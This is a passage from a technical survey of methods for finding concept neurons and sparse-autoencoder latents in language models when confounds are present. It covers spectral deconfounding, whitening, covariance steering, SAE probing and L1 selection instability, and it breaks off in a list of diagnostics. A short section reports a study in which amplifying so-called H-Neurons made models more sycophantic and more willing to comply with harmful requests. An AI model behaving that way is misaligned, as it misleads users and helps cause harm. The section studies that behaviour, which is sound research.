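Deleting components before a neuron search is a rough version of a method with a proof behind it. Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018), in *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models*, study a response *Y* that depends on a few predictors and on hidden confounds *H*, which also affect the predictors:

*Y* = *X*β + *H*δ + noise, with *X* = *H*Γ + *E*.

β is the sparse vector of weights that we want, with only *m* nonzero entries. Γ holds the covariance between each confound and each predictor, and *E* is the part of the predictors that has nothing to do with the confounds.

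Nobody observes *H*, but the predictors reveal some of it. The best linear prediction of *H*δ from *X* has some weight vector *b*, so the model becomes

*Y* = *X*(β + *b*) + noise.

A regression on *X* alone can only estimate the sum β + *b*. To recover β from that sum, the two parts must differ in some way. Ćevid and colleagues assume β is sparse and *b* is *dense*, meaning spread over many predictors with a tiny weight on each.

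Case B fits this pattern well. Writing the label as a linear function of the neurons and *c* gives each of the five concept neurons a weight of about 0.18 and each of the 400 confound neurons a weight of about 0.00017. The confound neurons still determine much of a probe's output because they all rise and fall together.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of *X* and choose a new value *D̃_k* for each singular value. The *Trim transform* caps them at the median, *D̃_k* = min(*D_k*, τ).
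2. Form the matrix *F* = Σ_k (*D̃_k*/*D_k*) *u_k* *u_k*ᵀ, and multiply both the activations and the labels by it.
3. Run the Lasso on *FX* and *FY*.

Capping works because *b* points mostly along the top components. Shrinking those components removes most of *Xb* but only a little of *X*β, unless the true predictors lie along the same directions.

In the running example, step 2 shrinks the confound's component about 22-fold. In case B, a concept neuron then has a correlation of about 0.37 with the transformed label. The confound neurons' correlations fall to the level of the noise neurons' correlations, the highest of which is about 0.27. The Lasso therefore tends to select the concept neurons first, whereas on the raw activations it would start with a confound neuron.

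Transforming the labels matters because capping the activations alone would leave a small part of the confound correlated with the original labels. The classes would then differ by about 0.63 on a concept neuron and 0.27 on a typical confound neuron, but the largest difference among the 400 confound neurons would be about 0.6.

### What the guarantee covers

Ćevid and colleagues prove that the error in β, summed over all predictors, is at most of the order

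σ *m* √(ln *d* / *n*) / λ_min,

where σ is the noise level and λ_min is the smallest variance of *X* in any direction. This is the rate that the ordinary Lasso achieves without any confounding. The proof covers dropping the top components and Lava as well as the Trim transform, and it has these main conditions:

- Every confound correlates with many predictors. Formally, the smallest singular value of Γ grows at least as fast as √*d*, while the variance of each single predictor stays bounded.
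- The largest singular value after the transformation is also of order √*d*. The median meets this condition when there are more predictors than examples.
- The transformation doesn't shrink the true predictors too much.

The bound limits the size of the errors in the weights, but it doesn't guarantee that the right predictors are selected, even when the weights are close to their true values. With more examples than predictors, some error remains no matter how many examples we add, because *b* depends on how widely the confound is spread, not on the sample size.

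In simulations with 200 examples, 600 predictors, 5 true predictors and 6 confounds, hidden confounding badly affected the plain Lasso, while the Trim transform and Lava did well throughout. Dropping exactly the top six components worked about as well, but dropping the wrong number, especially too few, gave a significantly larger error than the Trim transform. When there was no confounding, the Trim transform did about as well as the plain Lasso.

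The simulations also showed that cross-validation tends to choose an L1 penalty too weak for recovering β, because β + *b* predicts the response better than β does. The weak penalty had little effect on the Trim transform and Lava but a large effect on the *Puffer transform*, which sets all the singular values to the same constant.

Ćevid and colleagues also tested the method on the activity of 14,713 genes in 491 human muscle samples, for which 65 likely confounds had been recorded. They predicted one gene's activity from the others, before and after regressing out some of these confounds, and compared the two lists of up to 20 selected genes. In an example with five confounds removed, the Lasso's two lists had almost nothing in common. The Trim transform's and Lava's lists changed much less, and this advantage held on average over 500 genes. The test shows that their lists are less sensitive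 to those confounds, but not that the selected genes are the right ones.

### When the confound sits in a few units

Neural activations may violate the assumption that the confound affects many neurons. Suppose that in case B the confound affected only one neuron, with the same 5*c*. That neuron's correlation with the label would be 0.59, compared with 0.45 for a concept neuron. The confound's singular value would be about 97, so the Trim transform, which caps it at 63, would shrink it by about a third. The confound neuron's correlation would then be about 0.45, still higher than a concept neuron's, at about 0.41.

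Dropping the top component would do better in this case, lowering the confound neuron's correlation to about 0.15. But it would do the same to a single neuron that carried the concept strongly. Ćevid and colleagues note that in the extreme case, where a confound correlates with only one predictor, that predictor's weight would be impossible to estimate. The data would fit a neuron that encodes the concept and one that encodes the confound equally well.

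Some language models have units whose variance is thousands of times larger than the others', which breaks the condition that variances are bounded. Such a unit forms a top component of its own, and capping or dropping that component removes most of the unit's influence. This helps if the extreme unit is the confound. If the confound is something else, such as language, its component ranks below those of the extreme units, and dropping one or two components misses it. Capping shrinks every component above the median, so the confound's rank doesn't matter, which is the main practical reason to prefer the Trim transform when nobody knows what the top components are.

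### Binary labels

The theory also assumes that confounds and predictors are jointly Gaussian and that the response is numerical and depends linearly on the predictors, whereas a concept label takes only two values.

After multiplication by *F*, the labels are no longer binary. In case B, a positive example gets a label of about 0.43 if *c* = +1 and 1.57 if *c* = −1. Logistic regression needs classes, so the researcher must use the squared-error Lasso. This is a reasonable approximation for finding neurons, because least squares on two classes with the same covariance points in the same direction as the best linear classifier. But the formal guarantee no longer holds, because it requires noise that is independent of the activations.

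β also has a different meaning in probing. In the main application Ćevid and colleagues have in mind, the predictors cause the response, and β measures their effect. In a probing dataset, the text's property affects the activations, so β contains only the weights that best predict the label. It can therefore give weight to a neuron that only cancels noise in another.

### What whitening does to the distances between examples

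Whitening changes the spectrum most drastically, because it discards all information about which directions vary most. When there are at least as many neurons as examples, it also discards all information about how the examples are arranged relative to each other.

To see this, suppose we have centred the activations and that they span *n* − 1 dimensions, which is as many as *n* centred points can span. Let *Z* be the matrix whose rows are the whitened examples. A derivation in the proofs of Holstege and colleagues gives

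*ZZ*ᵀ = (*n* − 1)(*I* − **11**ᵀ/*n*),

where *I* is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of ones. The entries of *ZZ*ᵀ are the inner products between examples. Every example therefore has squared length (*n* − 1)²/*n*, and every pair has inner product −(*n* − 1)/*n*. The squared distance between any two examples is

2(*n* − 1)²/*n* + 2(*n* − 1)/*n* = 2(*n* − 1).

With 200 examples, every pair is about 20 apart, whether or not the two share a concept label or a confound value, so clustering or nearest-neighbour methods would find nothing. A max-margin classifier also has the same margin for every balanced labelling, so a wide margin on the training examples is no evidence that the labels mean anything.

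Shrinkage keeps the examples from all being equally far apart. Methods that rely on those distances need it, but a linear probe can work without it because its weights also apply to new examples, whose distances are not forced to be equal.

For a linear probe, the main danger is inflating low-variance noise, and its severity depends on the ratio of neurons to examples. In synthetic tests, Holstege and colleagues found that whitening without shrinkage did poorly when the two numbers were equal and better when there were more neurons than examples or fewer. The running example has 20 times as many neurons as examples, so the numbers are far from equal.

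### Whitening in practice

Holstege and colleagues used a synthetic dataset of 1,000 examples. One feature equals the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A second equals a confound plus the same noise, all multiplied by 5. The other features hold only noise. The confound agrees with the label on 90% of the training examples and half of the test examples.

A logistic probe on the raw features did worse as noise features were added, because it had more ways to fit the 10% of examples where the confound disagrees with the label. With whitening (including shrinkage), accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. When there were more noise features than examples, accuracy was lower but still far above that of the raw probe.

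Holstege and colleagues also derive the limit of the whitened classifier as the numbers of examples and noise features grow together. For this dataset, the formulas imply that in the limit the label feature changes the output by 0.97 and the confound changes it by 0.02. Convergence is slow. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 noise features, the same derivation before taking the limit gives about 0.64 for the label feature and 0.28 for the confound.

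The result also depends on how well the concept feature predicts the label. If we raise the noise in both features from a standard deviation of 0.1 to 1, the limits become 0.40 for the concept feature and 0.24 for the confound. When the concept feature is noisy, the confound adds useful information about the label, and whitening doesn't change that. Whitening only removes the advantage that the classifier's penalty gives to high-variance directions.

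The running example is harder. In case B, a whitened probe's output changes by only about 0.04 with the concept but by 0.6 with the confound, so its prediction follows the confound on almost every new example. An unwhitened max-margin probe is nearly identical because, with so many more neurons than examples, it already fits almost every label exactly.

The whitened probe is a poor detector, but its weights are useful for finding the concept neurons. When we map the weights back to the original neurons, a concept neuron gets about 0.016. Noise and confound neurons typically get 0.003 or less, and the largest weight among them is about 0.011. Ranking neurons by weight therefore puts the concept neurons at or near the top.

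Holstege and colleagues also tested whitening on three standard benchmarks, using the final-layer activations of fine-tuned networks. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the confound is the background, which usually matches the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to classify hair colour, and the confound is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify the logical relation between two sentences, and the confound is whether a negation word is present. The main measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the probe's accuracy on the combination of label and confound where it does worst.

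On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over a probe on the raw activations and by 23.6 points over a probe on standardised activations, where each coordinate is divided by its own standard deviation. Standardising alone was therefore about 10 points worse than using the raw activations, so per-neuron scaling can do harm as a first step. Whitening also gave significant gains on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Adding shrinkage to whitening helped on average for the two image datasets, but not significantly.

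Holstege and colleagues chose the ridge penalty without confound labels, so someone who doesn't know the confound can also get these gains. When they did use confound labels to build a balanced training sample, whitening still helped on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets. They acknowledge that the method assumes high-variance features are the spurious ones, and suggest that negation may not have high variance, which would explain the MultiNLI result. When the concept has more variance than the confound, whitening removes the concept's advantage.

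### Using the variation of other concepts

Labels for other concepts provide more information than the variance alone, even if the confound itself has no labels. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses them to reduce confounds in *steering vectors*, directions that researchers add to a model's activations during text generation to make a concept appear in the output. If the examples of a concept mostly share a topic, the vector also pushes the output towards that topic.

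Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), works as follows for a target concept *t*:

1. Average the activations of each concept class to get a mean μ_c, then average those means to get the grand mean μ_G.
2. For each class, compute the *scatter* *S_c*, the average of (*x* − μ_G)(*x* − μ_G)ᵀ over its examples. This includes both the variation within the class and the distance of the class from the grand mean.
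3. Form *A_t* = *S_t* − *r* × (average of *S_c* over the other classes), where *r* sets how heavily to penalise variation that the other classes share.
4. Take the *k* leading eigenvectors of *A_t*, which are the directions where the target's scatter most exceeds the penalised scatter of the others, and project μ_t − μ_G onto them.

A ten-class version of the running example shows why this can remove a confound. Suppose the concept neurons are 1 higher in the target class than in the other nine, and *c* = +1 on 80% of the target's examples but only half of the other classes' examples. Along the concept direction, the scatter is about 5 for the target and about 1 for the other classes. Along the confound direction, it is about 9,300 for the target and about 10,000 for the other classes. The confound varies slightly more in the other classes than in the target, so it gets a negative score,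 while the concept gets a positive one.

With unlimited data, projecting onto one eigenvector reduces the cosine similarity between the target's mean shift and the confound direction from 0.999 to about 0.14 with *r* = 1 and about 0.005 with *r* = 3.

Xenos and colleagues tested this with ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models. They grouped the examples into five topics by clustering their activations, then built two datasets of the same size, a balanced one and a skewed one with about 90% of its examples from one topic. A language model rated the steered outputs from 0 to 2 on whether the concept was present, relevance to the instruction, and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The comparison includes an *oracle*, which uses the topic labels to delete the topic direction.

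| Steering vector | Score, balanced data | Score, skewed data | Cosine with the topic direction, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target mean minus grand mean | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| CCS | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Oracle | not reported | 0.583 | 0 by construction |

The unprojected vector lost 46% of its score under the skew, and CCS lost 12%. Without any topic labels, CCS recovered about 86% of the difference between the unprojected vector and the oracle. The test is small, and the researchers planted the confound as a cluster that was already visible in the activations. A subtler confound, or one found only in the target's examples, might survive, because the method penalises only directions along which the other classes also vary.

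By the same reasoning, CCS can remove the concept when there are only two classes, positives and negatives. The grand mean then lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it along the concept direction. With *r* = 1 their scatters cancel, and nothing in the objective favours keeping the concept. This fits an experiment by Xenos and colleagues on AxBench, in which adding 5 to 10 other concepts to the shared class of negative examples clearly improved the score. The score peaked at 20 concepts and fell at 50, and they suggest that larger pools bring in noise and concepts correlated with the target. CCS would penalise any part of the target concept that other classes share.

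The method also needs a fair number of examples. With 100 examples per class and 4,000 neurons, noise alone produces directions in which the target's scatter is up to about 50, which would hide the concept's scatter of 5. Xenos and colleagues acknowledge that the scatter estimates become unreliable when data are very scarce.

In their main experiments, they also tuned *r* and *k* for each concept by scoring the steered text, and chose values of *r* from 0 to 300. A researcher who only wants to locate a concept has no such score to tune against. Fixing *k* = 32 and *r* = 1 lowered the AxBench scores by 0.14 to 0.19 compared with full tuning, but the method still beat every other steering method there.

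## Choosing among features learned by sparse autoencoders

Labelled examples are often scarce, but unlabelled activations are easy to collect from almost any text. A sparse autoencoder learns a new set of directions from millions of these activations, and the researcher then selects among those directions instead of the neurons. Researchers hope that a concept spread over several neurons, or one that shares its neurons with a confound, will have its own direction.

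### From neurons to latents

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list *z* of *m* non-negative numbers, the latents, and the decoder tries to rebuild *x* from them:

*z* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *e*), *x̂* = *b* + *Dz*.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *D* is the unit direction of one latent, and there are usually many more latents than neurons. Training sets *W*, *D*, *b* and *e* to minimise the squared difference between *x* and *x̂* while limiting how many latents are active at once. Some SAEs limit active latents with an L1 penalty on *z*, and TopK SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest latents for each token.

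If the concept and the confound vary independently in the training text, giving each its own latent lets the autoencoder describe the activations with few active latents. The training text is also separate from the labelled sample, so the imbalance in case B of the running example would not affect the dictionary.

However, the training objective favors latents that explain more variance. In the running example, a latent along the confound direction would reduce the reconstruction error by about 10,000, out of a total variance of 14,001. A latent along the concept direction would reduce it by 2.25, and one along a pure noise direction would reduce it by 1. An SAE could therefore fit these activations almost equally well without a concept latent.

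If the dictionary does have one latent for each direction, and we ignore the cut-off at zero, the concept latent combines the five concept neurons. Its correlation with the label is therefore 0.75, compared with 0.45 for a single concept neuron. In case B, the confound latent's correlation is 0.60. Ranking by t-score now puts the concept latent first, with 15.8 against 10.6 for the confound latent, whereas it put the confound first among the original neurons. Ranking by raw difference in means still puts the confound first, with 120 against 2.2.

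### Selecting latents and refitting a probe

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, selected latents in three steps:

1. Run the training examples through the model and the SAE's encoder, and keep the latents at the last token of each text.
2. Rank the latents by the absolute difference between their averages over positives and over negatives, and keep the top *k*.
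3. Train a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on those *k* latents alone.

This is the difference-in-means selection used for k-sparse probes, applied to latents. With 200 examples, the largest chance correlation rises from about 0.29 for 4,000 neurons to 0.34 for 131,072 latents. (Knockoff selection, which compares real latents with artificial decoys, is one way to control such errors.)

In case B, a list of 16 latents would probably include latents for both the concept and the confound, and the refitted probe would use both. The advantage over a dense probe (one trained on the whole activation vector) is that a person can inspect and remove the confound's latent.

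### Probes on latents against probes on activations

Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on SAE latents with probes on the full activations across 113 yes-or-no tasks, which included identifying front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences, athletes' sports and computer-generated text. They used Google's Gemma-2-9B and a public set of SAEs for it, and repeated the main results on Llama-3.1-8B. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents. The baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

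To imitate a researcher choosing a method, they picked the method that scored best on validation data for each task and recorded its AUROC on test data, first with the baselines alone and then with the SAE probes added.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They then varied the number of examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positives from 5% to 95%. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain at any setting, although they had the best validation score on as many as 40 tasks. They also tested flipping up to half the training labels. This corrupts the validation data too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe again gave no improvement.

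The results with few examples are the strongest evidence against the hope that SAEs would help, because a short list of meaningful latents should be most useful there. The researchers used the layer where the baselines did best, which may have favored the baselines. They also used test scores to choose *k* and the dictionaries, which may have favored the SAEs, and they acknowledge this as a slight leak of test data.

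For the last regime, they trained on ordinary data and tested on altered versions of eight tasks, for example with translated text or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The latent was sparse and easy to interpret, but it encoded an English phrase rather than its meaning.

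The latents did help expose confounds. In a task of separating human from ChatGPT text, one latent reached an AUROC of 0.82 although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same confound by running the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it responded most. An SAE makes this check more convenient, partly because public websites already list what many latents respond to.

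Other studies have reported better results for SAE probes. Some pool each latent over all the tokens of a text, for instance by taking its maximum. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this on 60 tasks, SAE probes beat a last-token baseline on 19.6% of them, compared with 2.2% without pooling. The figure fell to 8.7% when the baseline also pooled over tokens, using its own method. In 2025, Gallifant and colleagues reported an advantage for SAE probes that pooled latents, used the whole dictionary and replaced magnitudes with on-or-off values, but their baseline used only the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, argues that pooling alone doesn't explain the disagreement and that both findings can be right, because the studies also differ in features, classifiers and baselines.

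Newer dictionaries haven't clearly closed the gap with dense probes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations whose true features are known, so wrong labels can't explain a gap. Dense logistic regression detected these features with an average F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. The dense probes had plenty of training data, so this result is little evidence of how the methods compare on small samples.

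*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) changes how the latents are computed. An ordinary encoder estimates them in one step. The paper's method, ConSDL, solves an optimisation problem for each activation vector to find the sparse combination of dictionary directions that best reconstructs it. In a synthetic test, applying this kind of optimisation to an already trained SAE raised the average correlation between its latents and the true values from 0.83 to 0.98. This matters for selection because errors in a latent's value add noise to any probe that uses it. But the gain was small when the dictionary was poor, so ConSDL also uses the optimisation throughout training.

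However, the improvement didn't carry over to accuracy on the same 113 tasks. The table gives the average AUROC for probes on the single best latent and on the best five.

| Dictionary | Pythia-160M, 1 latent | Pythia-160M, 5 latents | GPT-2 Small, 1 latent | GPT-2 Small, 5 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| TopK SAE | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

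Choi and colleagues designed ConSDL mainly to make separate training runs agree, and they present these scores as evidence that this doesn't reduce accuracy. The comparison has no dense probe, so it doesn't show whether any of the dictionaries would beat one.

### A dominant component in the dictionary

A strong signal can distort the features an SAE learns as well as the choice among them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* studies the residual stream, where a few extreme activations can put most of the variance on the first principal component. The study trained TopK SAEs several times on the same data from different random starting points, then ranked the latents by importance, meaning how much the model's prediction error rises when a latent is set to zero in the reconstruction. A latent counts as recurring if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with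 that of a latent from another run.

The most important latents recurred less often than ordinary ones. The explanation is that a TopK SAE has many equally good ways to rebuild a signal along one direction. Let **v** be the dominant direction and **u** any direction perpendicular to it, and take two latents with directions

**d**₊ = cos θ **v** + sin θ **u** and **d**₋ = cos θ **v** − sin θ **u**.

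When both latents are equally active, their **u** components cancel and the sum points along **v**. This works for any angle θ and any **u**, so each training run can learn a different set of latents. The study calls such latents *tiles*.

Cancellation also makes tiles look important. If the signal has size *a*, removing both latents leaves a squared error of *a*², but removing only one leaves *a*²/(4 cos² θ). At θ = 80°, removing one latent leaves about 8.3 times as much squared error as removing both.

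The remedy, called *bypass*, subtracts the first component from the activations, trains the SAE on the rest and adds the component back after reconstruction. The table shows how it changed recurrence between two training runs on Pythia-1.4B.

| Layer | Variance on the first component | Top 50 latents that recur, ordinary SAE | Top 50 latents that recur, with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 14% | 68% |
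| 12 | 93% | 8% | 92% |
| 23 (last) | 11% | 96% | 92% |

Bypass is unnecessary at the last layer because the component no longer dominates there. In some models, simply leaving out the first token of each text may be enough. This reduces the component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

A researcher using someone else's SAE can exclude any latent whose squared cosine similarity with the first component is 0.01 or more, without changing the dictionary. In nine models this removed 0.7% to 3.9% of the active latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the 50 most important remaining latents recurred. The study also altered five latents chosen from the top 50 to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". With the original rankings, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After the exclusion, the success rates were 9%, 32% and 4%, so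 even the corrected ranking was a poor guide to the latents for grammatical number in two of the three models.

The damage is smaller when labels guide the selection. When the study picked 20 latents by their mutual information with the label on four text classification tasks, bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. Tiles may still appear in a list ranked by raw difference in means if extreme activations happen to be more common in one class.

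A dominant component also makes the usual measure of SAE quality, the share of variance explained, misleading. An SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained, and a weak concept could easily be in that unexplained third. This is probably less of a problem for most of the SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues used, because the error outside the first component is close to the overall error in most public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The gap is larger at layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, next to the layer they used, where the error outside the first component is about 1.6 times the overall error.

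### Supposed reasoning features

Some concepts may be hard for an SAE to capture even without a dominant component. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines latents that respond more to step-by-step reasoning than to other text. Reasoning can take many forms, but reasoning texts often share cues such as "wait" and "let's".

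Their argument models the activation on a reasoning text as

*h* = *a***v**₁ + *b***g**,

where **v**₁ is the direction of the cue and **g** is random variation spread evenly over *K* other perpendicular directions, with an average squared length of 1. The dictionary contains exactly these directions, so any loss comes from the sparsity penalty. With an L1 penalty of strength λ, the best code shrinks each coordinate of *h* by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that.

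The cue has its whole strength *a* on one coordinate, so it survives. The variation has a typical size of only *b*/√*K* on each coordinate, and as *K* grows nearly all of these fall below the threshold. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length of what remains is at most

*b*² √(2/π) exp(−*u*²/2) / *u*, where *u* = λ√*K* / (2*b*).

For example, if *a* = *b* = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue keeps 0.9 of its strength. The variation starts with the same squared length as the cue, but with 900 other directions, *u* is 3 and less than 0.3% of that squared length remains. This result applies to varied signals and doesn't imply that SAEs lose every weak concept. The concept in the running example lies along one direction, so it would count as a cue in this model. Ma and colleagues describe the analysis as a motivation for their experiments, since it leaves out how a real SAE learns its dictionary.

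Researchers tested 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 latents with the largest standardised difference in activation between reasoning texts and general web text. They then inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into the web text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active.

That range includes shifts as small as 0.2 standard deviations and uses the strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens. In the 14 combinations on the newer models, between 23% and 66% of the latents showed a large effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations. That still rules out a good part of a typical candidate list as evidence of reasoning.

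Next they used a language model to check 248 of the latents that had passed the first test. The model guessed what each latent detected, wrote non-reasoning text that should activate it, and paraphrased reasoning text so that the latent would stop activating. For example, one latent might respond to openers such as "Let's break down", and another to formal phrases such as "We are given". None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, and the language model classified 236 as confounds with high confidence.

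The second test is very strict because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so even a latent that tracked reasoning imperfectly would probably fail. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by activation differences, and leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many latents. Their result does show that a latent can have a large standardised difference between classes, the usual reason for selecting one, and still respond only to a phrase.

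### Whether the top latents can leave out a confound

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use selected latents to clean up a steering vector. Their method, SDCV, scores each latent by

*s* = |average over positives − average over negatives| / (σ₊² + σ₋²),

where σ₊² and σ₋² are its variances within the two classes. It multiplies the top *k* latents by a factor between 10 and 100, leaves the others unchanged and rebuilds the activations. The steering vector is then the difference in means, or the weights of a linear probe, computed on the rebuilt activations.

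On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhao and colleagues steered towards six concepts, including sycophancy and political speech. They measured success as the share of outputs showing the concept with steering minus the share without it. SDCV raised this difference in all 12 comparisons. They report gains of 4 to 16 percentage points, but their results include one gain of only 2 points, which is a single prompt out of the 50 used per concept. They also tried up to seven values of *k* and five multipliers. If they chose the best setting on the same prompts, some of the smaller gains could come from that choice.

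Amplifying the other latents instead usually made steering worse. This suggests that those latents carry less of the concept, but it doesn't test for a confound correlated with the label.

With the two ideal latents of case B in the running example, SDCV's score ranks the concept latent (1.1) above the confound latent (0.009), but only because the confound latent's values are large. The score divides a difference by variances, so shrinking all of a latent's values a thousandfold raises its score a thousandfold. A confound latent with the same pattern but values a thousand times smaller would score 9.4 and rank first.

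Selecting the concept latent may not be enough, because SDCV also keeps the unselected latents. In case B, the difference-in-means vector has a component of 2.2 along the concept and 120 along the confound. Multiplying the concept latent by 10 raises the concept component to only 22. Multiplying it by 100 raises the component to 224, and the vector then points mostly along the concept. If both latents are among the top *k*, both are amplified and the ratio stays the same. Zhao and colleagues used at least 50 latents, so a confound could easily be among them.

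A researcher who has confound labels can compare the classes within each confound group, as with neurons. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes an SAE benchmark task that uses such labels differently. The task trains a probe on data where a target feature and a spurious one occur together, then deletes the latents most associated with the spurious feature.

Without labels, the researcher has to recognise the confound from the texts that activate each latent. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this by having one language model describe the top eight latents for a task and another rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on altered test data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. These gains were small compared with the loss the altered data had caused. Descriptions can also be wrong. One latent that identified Italian places with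 an AUROC of 0.989 had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Deleting a single latent may also miss part of the confound, because a larger dictionary can split one property among several latents. In an image model, Choi and colleagues found that one ConSDL latent for golden retrievers corresponded to six latents in a dictionary four times as large, which represented details such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. A confound such as language could split the same way, and the probe could still use any part the researcher failed to recognise.

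## Whether the same neurons are chosen again

Repeating a search on new examples often gives a different list of neurons, even when both lists predict the concept equally well. This usually happens because some groups of neurons rise and fall together, and a search with an L1 penalty selects neurons within each group almost at random.

### Why L1 picks arbitrarily from a correlated group

Suppose two neurons are near-copies. A weight of 0.4 on one gives almost the same output as a weight of 0.2 on each, and the sum of absolute weights is 0.4 either way. The L1 penalty is therefore the same for either neuron alone or both together, so noise in the sample determines which are chosen. A ridge penalty favours the even split.

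A shared confound creates groups of correlated neurons. In the running example, each confound neuron has activation 5*c* plus noise of variance 1. Any two of them therefore share 25 of their 26 units of variance and correlate at about 0.96, although neither encodes the concept. Two concept neurons correlate at only 0.2.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved a version of this for the Lasso. In their setting, the label depends on a hidden variable *Z* and, slightly less strongly, on an observed variable *X*₃. The researcher sees *Z* only through two noisy copies, *X*₁ and *X*₂. As the sample grows and the noise in the copies shrinks, the probability that the Lasso picks *X*₁ first and *X*₃ second approaches one half, and the same holds for *X*₂. The Lasso therefore almost always picks only one copy before *X*₃, and the two copies are equally likely to be the one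 it picks. The proof covers a narrow case, since the Lasso can pick both copies before *X*₃ when *Z* has a stronger effect.

In case B, the 400 confound neurons act as the copies. Their sample correlations with the label differ only by noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so each has a 1 in 400 chance of being the best of them on a fresh dataset. Resampling the same dataset hides some of this arbitrariness because the noise in the original examples carries over to every resample. The best confound neuron in the full sample is also the best in about 15% of random half-samples, so agreement between resamples overstates the agreement to expect on new data.

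### The claim that a few neurons drive hallucination

Language models sometimes give plausible but false answers, called hallucinations. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) claimed that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons can predict hallucinations. They asked each model trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, ten times per question, and kept 1,000 that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then had another language model mark the words that contained the answer.

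Gao and colleagues used each neuron's *contribution* rather than its raw activation. A neuron's contribution is the length of the vector it adds to its layer's output, divided by the length of the whole output. They averaged this over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens. They then trained an L1 logistic regression to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from everything else, and called the neurons with positive weights *H-Neurons*.

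The table gives the percentage of answers that a classifier using these neurons labelled correctly, with the result for the same number of random neurons in brackets. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the last column uses questions about things that don't exist.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
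| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The selected neurons did better than random ones in every case except on invented entities in Llama-3.1-8B, where they did worse than guessing. But questions that a model always gets wrong probably differ from those it always gets right in other ways, such as how rare the people and places in them are. Including the other tokens as negatives excludes neurons that are active throughout a response, but not neurons that respond to rare names, which tend to appear in the answer itself.

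Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when challenged, and comply with harmful requests. The trend wasn't always steady, and Gemma-3-4B, for example, gave in to challenges more often at first, then less often. The researchers concluded that the neurons encode *over-compliance*, a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of the truth. Because the classifiers also worked on the models' base versions, they concluded that this tendency exists before instruction tuning.

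### Five diagnostics

A later study, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Each has 34 layers of 10,240 feed-forward neurons, which makes 348,160 features. The study used at most 2,000 questions from each of three datasets, and then discarded any question with between one and nine correct answers out of ten, so there were at least 174 features per example. Its protocol has five parts:

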